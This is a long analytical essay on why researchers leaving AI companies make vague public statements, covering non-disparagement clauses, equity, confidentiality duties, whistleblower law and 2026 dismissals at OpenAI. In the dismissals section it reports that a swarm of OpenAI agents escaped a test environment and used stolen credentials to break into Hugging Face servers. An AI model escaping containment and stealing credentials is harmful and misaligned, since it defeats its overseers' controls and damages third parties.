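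Liguori's objections began with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Liguori learned more about the contract while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how they could work on "AI for good" without mentioning it. A senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says that those containing the word "genocide" were removed under a policy against aggressive language.

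In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against such a deal. She stopped working, used up her sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

Her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many DeepMind employees had to accept the clause to be hired. In that respect it was harsher than OpenAI's exit papers. Ines could refuse an exit agreement, at a price, but an employee who signed a lifetime clause when hired is already bound by it when leaving. However, nobody has reported that Google threatened anyone's vested shares.

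According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Liguori told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the clause. She published her resignation letter, gave interviews and released the contract. She had long been prepared for dismissal, but told Breese that "being sued by Google is different".

She was also specific. She named both contracts and told an interviewer for Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that people inside Google and an outside consultancy had warned the company in advance that Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations. She said the consultancy had advised against supplying AI tools. Her resignation letter also raised a much broader objection. In the part Biddle quoted, she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

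Her former colleagues then read their own contracts, and some found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where several compared the restriction to George Orwell's *1984*. Andreas Kirsch wrote on X on 21 October that staff were afraid to speak about AI safety as well as warfare (Ette Media reproduces the post).

The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post's reporters had examined one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. This is limited evidence, and nobody has disclosed how many employees have the clause, but Google didn't deny that the clause existed.

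A Google executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce its ban on criticism after employment against people who have left. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the ban from contracts for new employees. The company also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

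Neither change gave current employees a right to criticise Google in public. Radar Digital describes the deleted passage as the one that extended the ban beyond the end of employment, which suggests that the ban still applies during employment.

The executive's statement gives people planning to leave some protection, although less than a new contract would. In English law, someone who relies on a promise not to enforce a contract term can often use that promise as a defence. A former employee who criticised Google the day after the statement would have had a good defence to a lawsuit. But a company can usually withdraw such a promise with reasonable notice, and the term then applies to anything people say afterwards. A lifetime clause may outlast several chief executives. The staff therefore asked Google to change the existing contracts too.

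Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that Google was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively, but gave no source. About 1,200 employees in London were also due to vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. Management argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies people work on.

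Steinhorn also reports that Liguori did some research and concluded that no other leading AI company has such a restrictive clause. This is only moderate evidence, because Liguori campaigns on this subject and companies don't publish all their contracts. But it fits what OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2024 about removing their own clauses.

### How courts and regulators treat the clauses

The Google dispute is partly about whether the company could enforce the clause. The law on this depends on the country, the employee's position and the subject of the criticism.

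In the United States and England, a contract normally binds people only if each side gives something in return. Severance pay in exchange for silence easily meets this test. It is less clear that OpenAI's exit agreements did, because the company offered leavers only equity they had already earned. A lawyer for Ines could have argued that OpenAI gave her nothing new. OpenAI could have answered that the equity had carried the condition from the start, so she had never owned it outright. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements before a court had to decide.

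American labour law also limits these clauses. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together, ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital. The hospital had offered severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to 11 employees it was laying off. The Board held that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful because it pressed people to give up their right to discuss working conditions.

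That ruling would help some AI researchers much more than others. The law behind it excludes managers and supervisors, and so probably excludes anyone who led a safety team. It protects speech connected with pay and working conditions, so a warning that a model might help someone build a weapon may not qualify. The Board also tends to reverse its own rulings when a new president appoints new members.

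Several states also restrict these clauses. A forum user in *Do AI companies make their safety researchers sign a non* lists California, Washington, New York and New Jersey, but suspects that their laws mostly protect people who report crimes or sexual harassment. This is broadly right for California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. An exit agreement there can't stop someone from discussing unlawful acts at work, but releasing a model too early may not be unlawful. California also requires employers to give people at least five business days to consult a lawyer about an exit agreement. A week usually has five business days, so OpenAI's short deadline may have been the legal minimum.

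British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing when doing so is in the public interest. The protection continues after they leave the job, and a contract can't remove it. Radar Digital rightly points out that not all public criticism qualifies. Liguori's view that Google should not sell AI to armies is moral and political, and might well not be protected.

The British government announced further limits on non-disclosure agreements in November 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that victims of crime or workplace harassment would be free to speak to anyone, whatever they had signed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, welcomed the plan but asked him to extend it to old agreements and to people who warn about AI. As announced, the plan would do little for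 a safety researcher whose complaint involves neither crime nor harassment.

Wynn-Williams's own case shows that companies sometimes enforce these clauses. She had signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and later published a critical memoir. In March 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, which disputes the book, obtained an order that she stop promoting it. The order came from an emergency arbitrator, a private decision-maker who acts in place of a court. In a public lecture in November 2026, she said she still couldn't discuss her case.

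### How an unenforceable clause can silence people

One of the DeepMind employees told the Washington Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." An unenforceable clause does intimidate people, but that may not be the reason for it, since companies often copy terms from one contract to the next without much thought.

Suppose Ines has signed a lifetime ban on criticising her former employer, and her lawyer thinks she would probably win if the company sued. She estimates a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit, which would cost £400,000 to defend, so her expected cost is £8,000. English courts usually order the loser to pay most of the winner's costs, which lowers that figure, but she would have to find much of the money first and live with the case for a year or two. Criticising the company earns her nothing, so she might reasonably leave criticism out of her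 public statement even though she thinks the ban is unenforceable.

Most people in Liguori's position have a contract with the word "lifetime" in it and a former employer worth trillions of dollars, but no lawyer's estimate to go by. Liguori told Ette Media that "our perception of the boundaries" differs from "the real boundaries", and she learned where the real ones were by crossing them. That is a lot to ask of someone whose complaint feels less urgent than hers did.

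Research on clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor suggests that people sometimes obey contract terms no court would uphold. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, found that employees with such a clause were less likely to move to a competitor, even in American states such as California, where the clause had no legal force. However, changing jobs isn't the same as criticising an employer, and people who sign these clauses may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure.

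OpenAI's arrangement depended even less on the courts. A company that sues a critic for damages has to show that the criticism caused a loss, which is difficult when the criticism is one post among thousands. But OpenAI controlled the unit ownership records and organised the tender offers, so it could have cancelled Ines's units or left her out of a sale without suing her. To challenge that, she would have had to sue OpenAI and pay for the lawsuit while the company kept the disputed money.

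Keeping a clause secret also prevents the people bound by it from comparing terms. The DeepMind employees started to organise within weeks of learning that they had the same clause. OpenAI's former staff had promised not to acknowledge theirs, so each of them could easily have believed that no one else had the same terms, or that nobody else minded.

### Whether the clauses explain vague statements

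A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism but not facts. A departing researcher bound only by this clause will probably publish a statement without criticism, though it might include many neutral details about projects and dates.

A clause forbidding criticism would be enough to explain what some departure statements leave out. Saunders wrote a few lines that described his work and gave no reason for leaving. Sutskever's farewell of 14 May 2024 praised OpenAI and its leaders, at a time when OpenAI still used its old exit agreements. Neither statement proves that its writer had signed anything, and Sutskever had other possible reasons to be gracious.

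The statements that readers find most puzzling criticise the company, or seem to, but omit the facts. A ban on criticism would ordinarily cover Leike's remark about "shiny products", and OpenAI had not yet released anyone from such a ban when he published it, so he had either not signed one or decided to take the risk. Either way, the clause can't explain why he didn't name the products or describe the "breaking point", because he had already made the kind of criticism it forbids.

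Clauses that forbid criticism probably lead some departing researchers to write vaguely, because companies choose whom to pursue. A researcher might guess that her former employer would ignore a gloomy sentence about culture but would call its lawyers if she named an executive, so she would criticise in general terms and leave out the details. But naming executives and describing incidents also create other risks, such as a libel claim, a breach of confidentiality or the loss of a friend, and these remain when there is no clause.

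A clause could also lead departing researchers to criticise the industry instead of their employer. If Ines's contract stops her from criticising her own company, she might write that "AI developers are moving too fast", which accuses nobody in particular. Many departure statements contain sentences like that. Whether they are safe depends on the clause's wording, since the promise that Habryka described at Anthropic also covered remarks that might hurt the company's business.

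OpenAI released its former staff from these clauses in 2024, which allows a rough test. If the clauses were the main reason for vagueness, statements about the company should then have become more specific, and some did. Saunders, who had earlier answered "No comment", testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods OpenAI's security had been weak enough for him or hundreds of other engineers to steal its most advanced models. The release may have made this detailed accusation possible, if he had signed the papers, but the passage of time and an invitation from the Senate may have done so too.

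Others felt free to criticise AI companies but still stayed general and left out internal details. Steven Adler's warning about AI labs came in January 2025, eight months after OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard papers. Jacob Coxon's charges against OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 were harsh and very broad, and a writer worried about a ban on criticism would probably not have published them. Hitzig and Robinson both criticised OpenAI in major publications in 2026, relying largely on facts that were already public.

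Sharma's letter fits the explanation poorly too. He left Anthropic in February 2026, well after the company said it was removing these clauses and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic had used them mostly in severance agreements, and he gives no sign of having received severance. He also told readers in a footnote that a duty of confidentiality was holding him back. If he had also been under a non-disparagement clause, Anthropic's stated policy would have allowed him to say so there.

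Liguori criticised Google DeepMind openly despite a lifetime clause forbidding it, and the clause did not make her statements any vaguer. Alex Turner also criticised the company openly, but he may never have had such a clause, since the reports of lifetime clauses concern employees in London. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, his essay, recounts that senior management had insisted Google wouldn't sign the Pentagon deal, and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed a detailed counterproposal to policy staff, who let it lapse.

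Her example can easily mislead, though, because people who obey a clause attract little notice. An employee who reads the word "lifetime" and decides not to criticize the company publishes a cheerful note or none at all, so nobody adds the resignation to a list of cryptic ones. The two employees who complained about the clause to the Washington Post would not give their names. Non-disparagement clauses may therefore have suppressed a great deal of criticism since 2024, but they may explain very little about the vague warnings that became famous.

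## Equity and what a critical statement can cost

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, so a former employee may have a financial reason to be careful even if no contract forbids her from criticizing the company. How strong that reason is depends on whether she has already earned the shares and whether she can sell them.

### Shares that people lose by leaving

A researcher who resigns normally loses her unvested equity whatever she says about the company, so protecting those shares is usually not why departing researchers stay quiet, though people often assume it is. Ines, the invented researcher, would have lost her 1,800 unvested shares whether she published a glowing farewell or an angry one.

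Unvested equity helps explain when people leave and why they say little beforehand. Suppose each of Ines's shares is worth $1,333. In her last year she was earning 100 shares a month, or about $133,000, on top of her salary. That gave her a strong reason to put off resigning and to avoid being dismissed. A researcher who became alarmed in January might say nothing in public until she left in June, and readers who looked only at events in June would miss what had alarmed her.

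Jacob Coxon, included for comparison because he worked on training models, left Anthropic without waiting for his stock to vest. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their stock vests. Two more months would have taken him to early November, a couple of weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Axios accurately reported in its headline that he gave up his equity to leave the company. He lost the shares by leaving, and his post about it did not lose him any more. Coxon saw the loss as a reason to believe him: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still has equity in OpenAI, where he worked before.

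Some companies, however, offer to speed up vesting for people who sign an exit agreement. Ines's company might let 600 of her 1,800 unvested shares vest at once if she signs a general release and a non-disparagement clause. At $1,333 a share, the offer is worth about $800,000. If she accepts, her unvested equity has helped buy her silence, but only because she signed the clause. Without such an offer, the shares she forfeited can't be the reason she leaves anything out of later statements.

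### Shares that people have earned but cannot sell

Former employees who hold vested equity in a private company still have a reason to be cautious about criticizing it, because the company sets the terms of its tender offers.

OpenAI used to give former employees worse terms than current ones when they sold shares. Until June 2024, its rules let the company decide who could take part in a sale (CNBC, 2024). It had held three rounds of sales by then, in mid-2021, spring 2023 and the following winter. CNBC reported that former employees typically sold months after current ones, and that in at least two rounds they could sell only $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier offers also penalised former employees who had joined competitors.

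Under those rules, someone with $4 million of vested units would have needed at least two rounds to sell them all, and almost two years passed between OpenAI's first round and its second. CNBC also saw messages suggesting that future "donation rounds" would probably be only for active employees. Some safety researchers plan to give away much of what they earn, so being excluded from a donation round could matter even to someone who didn't want to be rich.

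OpenAI changed its policy in June 2024, a few weeks after the scandal over its exit papers, and gave current and former staff the same sales limit. Later sales were more open. Fortune noted that the next one might let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his colleagues sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported plans for a sale open to current and former employees with two years at the company. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) put the final total at $6.6 billion and the number of sellers at more than 600, an average of almost $11 million each. About 75 people reached the limit of $30 million.

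OpenAI had therefore given up its most obvious way of punishing critics, although a company can usually reverse a change to its own policy. Forum readers also noticed that the company's promise not to cancel units did not cover a term that let it buy them back at fair market value. A critic forced to sell would get a reasonable price but miss any later growth. The 2025 sale valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. By December 2026 the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

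Shareholders also have a financial reason not to damage a company's value, but for most former employees it is a weak one. If an accusation took 1 percent off the value of a trillion-dollar company, investors would lose $10 billion, but a person with $4 million in shares would lose only $40,000. Few departure statements could do nearly that much damage. Coxon's widely read post appeared while Anthropic was preparing to list. Two months later the company sold its shares at $83 each, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. It had proposed $70 to $78 nine days before trading began. The price might have been higher without Coxon's post, but Anthropic's other shareholders still did well.

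### An illustrative calculation

A small chance of losing the shares altogether is a more serious worry, especially for someone who owns little else. The figures below are illustrative, and the 2 percent risk isn't an estimate for any real company.

Ines has vested equity worth $4 million, which is 85 percent of her wealth. She is thinking of publishing a specific accusation and believes there is a 2 percent chance she would lose all her shares if she did.

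1. Her total wealth is $4 million ÷ 0.85, or about $4.71 million. Without the shares she would have about $0.71 million, which is 15 percent of what she has now.
2. Her expected loss is 2 percent of $4 million, or $80,000.
3. The expected loss understates the problem, because losing most of what she owns would hurt far more than losing a little many times over. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which treats every halving of a person's wealth as equally bad, however rich the person is.
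4. The next step is to find the certain loss, L, that would be exactly as bad as the risk. Measured in millions of dollars, L satisfies ln(4.71 − L) = 0.98 × ln(4.71) + 0.02 × ln(0.71).
5. Subtracting ln(4.71) from both sides gives ln(1 − L/4.71) = 0.02 × ln(0.15), which is about −0.038.
6. So 1 − L/4.71 is about 0.963, and L is about 3.7 percent of her wealth, or $175,000.

Publishing the accusation is therefore as bad for Ines financially as a certain loss of about $175,000, which is more than twice her expected loss. The difference arises because so much of her wealth is in one company. If the same $4 million were half of her wealth, the equivalent certain loss would be about $110,000, and if it were a tenth, about $84,000, hardly more than the expected loss.

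Equity could make a statement vague without suppressing it. Suppose Ines removes the incident and the executives' names and writes only that the company is moving too fast. If this lowers the chance of losing her shares from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the equivalent certain loss, calculated by the same method, falls to about $9,000. Deleting a few details saves her the equivalent of $166,000, and she can still feel that she has warned people.

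The calculation leaves out whatever good she thinks the details would do. A researcher who believes her accusation might prevent a disaster could easily decide it is worth $175,000, particularly if she would still have a well-paid career. But she would have to believe the details would achieve more than a general warning, which would cost her much less.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo had to consider a much larger loss when he left OpenAI in April 2024. Anyone who refused to sign the company's exit papers risked losing their vested units, and he refused. He wrote on LessWrong that the equity he had given up would probably have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued it at about $1.7 million. In the illustrative calculation, by comparison, a 2 percent risk is as bad as losing less than 4 percent of Ines's wealth for certain.

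In the end he kept the units, because OpenAI promised that May not to cancel anyone's. Accounts that say he gave up his equity are right about his choice but not about the outcome.

Coxon's choice differed from Kokotajlo's, although people might describe both men as having given up equity over safety. Coxon lost shares he had not yet earned, and would have lost them even if he had left quietly. Kokotajlo risked shares he already owned so that he could remain free to criticise the company.

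### What a stock-market listing changes

A former employee who can sell her shares on a stock exchange doesn't need the company to invite her to sell. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both started preparing to list. AP (2026) reported OpenAI's confidential filing about a week after Anthropic disclosed its own plans. Only Anthropic has listed so far.

Before the listing, Anthropic's staff had depended on private sales, such as the tender offer that Smalera says the company completed in April 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that its Class A shares had no public market before the offering. They began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

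Most existing shareholders could not sell all their shares at once because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), current and former employees and consultants, along with non-founder directors and officers, could sell up to 10 percent of the group's locked-up shares from the first trading day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the lock-up ends for further blocks of shares on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. A much larger block follows the company's annual results, and the remaining shares become available in stages over the next year.

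Former employees therefore still have a large financial stake in the company. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 the day after trading began, so a person who had sold a tenth of her shares on the first morning still held the rest when the price fell by about a fifth. She might reasonably prefer not to annoy anyone until she can sell them.

But a lock-up gives the company much less power over an individual critic than a tender offer does. The dates are public and apply to large groups of shareholders, so Anthropic would find it hard to exclude one person quietly. Once the lock-up ends, a critic can sell her shares through a broker. The listing should considerably weaken Anthropic's power over its former staff, although many will have to wait until well into 2027 to sell all their shares.

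Public trading may also give former researchers a new reason to leave out details. American law restricts trading on important information that a company has not made public. If a former researcher sold her shares and revealed a damaging test result a week later, investigators might ask whether she had sold because of it. She could avoid the question by waiting to sell, waiting to speak, or leaving out the result.

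OpenAI's former staff will have to keep relying on tender offers for some time. EconoTimes reported on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI had moved its listing to the first half of 2027 and cut the amount it hoped to raise from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, after investors showed less interest than expected. If investors remain hesitant, OpenAI may find it harder to arrange another large sale for staff, and people who want to sell will have more reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides who can take part.

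Google DeepMind offers a rough comparison because its parent company, Alphabet, has long been publicly traded, so former employees can sell their Alphabet stock without waiting for a tender offer. Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori, both comparison cases who objected to military work, wrote some of the most detailed criticism by anyone leaving an AI company. This fits the idea that people speak more freely when they can sell their shares, but two people can't establish it. Liguori was also willing to risk a lawsuit from Google, so she would probably have spoken out even if she had been unable to sell her shares.

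### Whether shareholders write more vaguely

Coxon's case suggests that equity is not the main reason for vague statements. He had no Anthropic shares to protect, yet his charges against the company were general. He gave Axios a simpler reason for not describing an incident, saying he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His OpenAI equity doesn't seem to have restrained him either, because his post was, if anything, harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic.

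Kokotajlo's statements became more specific after he learned that he would keep his equity. In the spring of 2024, when he thought he had given it up, he publicly explained his departure in one general line about losing confidence in OpenAI. In June, after the company promised he would keep it, he told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had approved it. He was probably brief at first because he hadn't decided how much to say, as he told other forum users at the time. He may have felt safer by June, but fear of losing the equity can't explain his earlier brevity if he believed in April that it was already gone.

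Current employees usually have the most to lose, since a dismissal would cost them their salary and unvested equity. But two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon in September 2026, while the company was preparing to list its shares. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Both men very probably had Anthropic shares, so it is remarkable that they said this where future investors could read it.

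However, neither of them accused Anthropic's leaders of a particular bad decision. The incidents Marks mentioned, in which AI models broke out of test environments, were already public, and he attributed them to "multiple developers". Their posts show that shareholders can make very alarming general statements, but not that they feel free to reveal something damaging about their own company.

William Saunders came closer to doing that when he told a Senate subcommittee about OpenAI's weak security in September 2024. He had worked there for three years and probably still had vested units. By then OpenAI had relaxed its terms, so he was risking less money than he would have been when he left in February. His earlier "No comment" fits the equity explanation better than anything Kokotajlo or Coxon wrote.

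Mrinank Sharma's letter is harder to judge. He left Anthropic in February 2026 after about two years in San Francisco, long enough to have earned some equity in the company. Two months later, Anthropic completed a tender offer that valued it at $350 billion. If former staff could take part, Sharma had good reason not to upset the company when he left. By November, its 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at a new offer price, so anyone who kept their shares did better than those who sold in the tender. But a shareholder concerned mainly with money would have been safer writing a short, friendly note than a letter about a world in peril.

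Anthropic's lock-up will be a better test. If its former researchers have been vague because of their equity, some of them should become more specific as they sell their shares during 2027, including people who left years earlier and have no other new reason to speak. Former OpenAI researchers shouldn't become more specific until they can sell freely too.

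## Duties to keep company information confidential

Former employees still have to keep the company's secrets, even if they have sold all their shares and never signed an exit agreement. Mrinank Sharma gave this duty as his reason for not sharing the two documents he mentioned in his letter.

### What the duty covers

Confidentiality agreements like the one Ines, the invented researcher, signed on her first day usually define company information broadly. The definition covers source code, training methods, internal documents and often what people said in meetings. The information doesn't have to be valuable. Most agreements exclude anything that has become public through no fault of the employee.

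Trade-secret law adds to the duties in a contract and can apply even to people who never signed one. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it. A training method easily meets this test. An executive's decision to ignore a warning probably doesn't, since a competitor could hardly profit from knowing it. Safety test results are harder to classify, but a competitor would certainly want to know if an unreleased model had completed 41 of 50 hacking tasks.

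Trade secret law can also punish a disclosure more heavily than contract law does. A company that sues Ines for damages for breaking a promise of confidentiality normally has to show what the disclosure cost it. If she wilfully revealed a trade secret, a court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages, and in serious cases prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

Suppose Ines wants to write, "In March the leadership released the model although it had completed 41 of 50 hacking tasks." A reporter checking this would look for the test log, the email that sent the score to the executives, and the record of who approved the launch. These records are internal, so the details that point to them are company information. Without those details, she can only write something like "The leadership releases models too early," which is her opinion and reveals nothing confidential.

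A confidentiality duty therefore tends to produce criticism without facts, which describes most of the departure statements that puzzle readers.

Ines may leave out more than she has to, because she can't easily tell where the duty ends. Even a harmless-looking phrase like "a cyber test last spring" tells competitors something about a model if the company was testing only one that spring. A lawyer would probably tell her to delete the phrase, since keeping it has no legal benefit for her.

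But the duty rarely prevents a writer from saying that something has been left out. Ines could write that she had warned the board about a test in March and was not free to describe it. A strict reading of her contract might forbid even that, though suing over it would be odd. Sharma did something similar when he gave the titles of his documents, but few other departing researchers have told readers that much.

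### Details a researcher would withhold anyway

Some safety researchers know things that would be dangerous to publish. If Ines had found a series of questions that got a model to help someone make a pathogen, she would keep the questions to herself even if the company released her from every promise of confidentiality.

The researcher would choose to leave out the questions and the model's answers because publishing them would be dangerous. If the company hadn't fixed the problem, she might also avoid naming the model. The date of the test, the decision to launch and the names of the people who made that decision would be safe to publish, but her contract covers those details too.

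Danger is therefore a good explanation for missing technical detail but a poor one for missing names and decisions. Sharma had worked on defences against bioterrorism and surely knew some things he would never publish. But he cited his confidentiality agreements as the reason for withholding the contents of his documents, and their titles suggest that they dealt with how Anthropic was run. He may have had both reasons for withholding some of the contents.

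### The open letter of June 2024

The best-known complaint about confidentiality is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there.

The signatories say that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee them effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But the signatories write that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that may be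 at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't solve this problem because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
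3. It will support open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Ines could criticise the launch publicly under the principle of open criticism, but she might have to leave out the test score if it was a trade secret. Only the last principle would clearly let her publish the score. Even then, the signatories accept that she should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process if the company has one.

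Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, was sympathetic but found the allegations thin. He counted one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's testing of GPT-4, which Microsoft denied at the time. He also objected that people who sign such letters don't connect their "high-level hand-wringing" to particular products and policies, and say little about what safe development would look like.

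As Newton acknowledged, the signatories had already answered the first complaint in the letter by saying that their agreements forbade them to disclose more. This is a fair answer for incidents, because listing internal failures would have broken the agreements that they wrote the letter to change.

Confidentiality is a much weaker answer to the complaint about safe development, because nobody needs company secrets to propose a rule for testing a model before launch. Newton preferred a 165-page paper published the same day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which described a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and the dangers along the way. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner that April for leaking, so he had more reason than most to be careful with its secrets.

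### What the companies have changed since

The companies have made the most progress on the request about criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped most of their non-disparagement terms in 2024, and Google has started to do the same.

AI companies have also created more ways to complain internally. Platformer reported that OpenAI had set up a hotline for anonymous employee concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to have an internal process for anonymous complaints. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, the company must send monthly updates to the person who complained and report to its officers and directors at least every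 quarter, leaving out any who are accused in the complaint.

The signatories asked for a process that also reached regulators and an outside organisation, so an internal process gives them less than they wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved somewhat towards outside scrutiny by giving independent evaluators more access. Sam Altman announced on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding that access. But evaluators study what the company lets them see, and an employee who approaches them privately may be breaking confidentiality rules.

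The request about publishing confidential information has made the least progress, since dropping a ban on criticism doesn't affect it.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang shows that researchers can lose their jobs in a dispute over confidentiality. The three did not resign, so their case is a comparison with those who did, but anyone thinking of leaving OpenAI could see what happened to them.

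In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let two outside groups, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak was the groups' technical contact at OpenAI and that Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter that July calling for pacing.

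OpenAI announced the three researchers' departures in early October. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company later told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns.

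The researchers call these reasons a pretext and say they learned few specifics. Korbak was told that the problem was "the way I communicated with METR", but not which message or conversation, and received nothing in writing. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three researchers' public letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before passing them on.

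Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and had not been able to get the IT department to revoke her access afterwards.

More details came out at the end of the month, when 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had apparently checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. The lawmakers asked the company to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them.

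Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Disappearing messages would help someone leak documents, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and they leave little evidence. The two sides may also mean different things by "confidential". Balesni might have removed every name and number from a document and believed that nothing secret remained, while OpenAI regarded the whole document as confidential. That difference wouldn't settle Wang's case, which is about accessing information, not sharing it.

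OpenAI's own statements have been as vague as many departure statements. The company may have good reasons, such as the employees' privacy or a possible lawsuit, but it could probably have described the type of information without revealing any of it.

The vagueness may frighten other employees more than a clear rule would. They can't know which conversations are safe if fired colleagues don't know which ones led to their dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes a similar point about a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

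The October dismissals can't have influenced the vague statements of 2024 or Sharma's letter. If they affect what departing researchers say, those who leave OpenAI from now on will probably be more guarded about anything they discussed with outside evaluators.

### Which disclosures the law protects

A researcher can sometimes reveal confidential information legally, but usually only to an authority. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, for example, gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, but not to someone who reveals it in a post on X.

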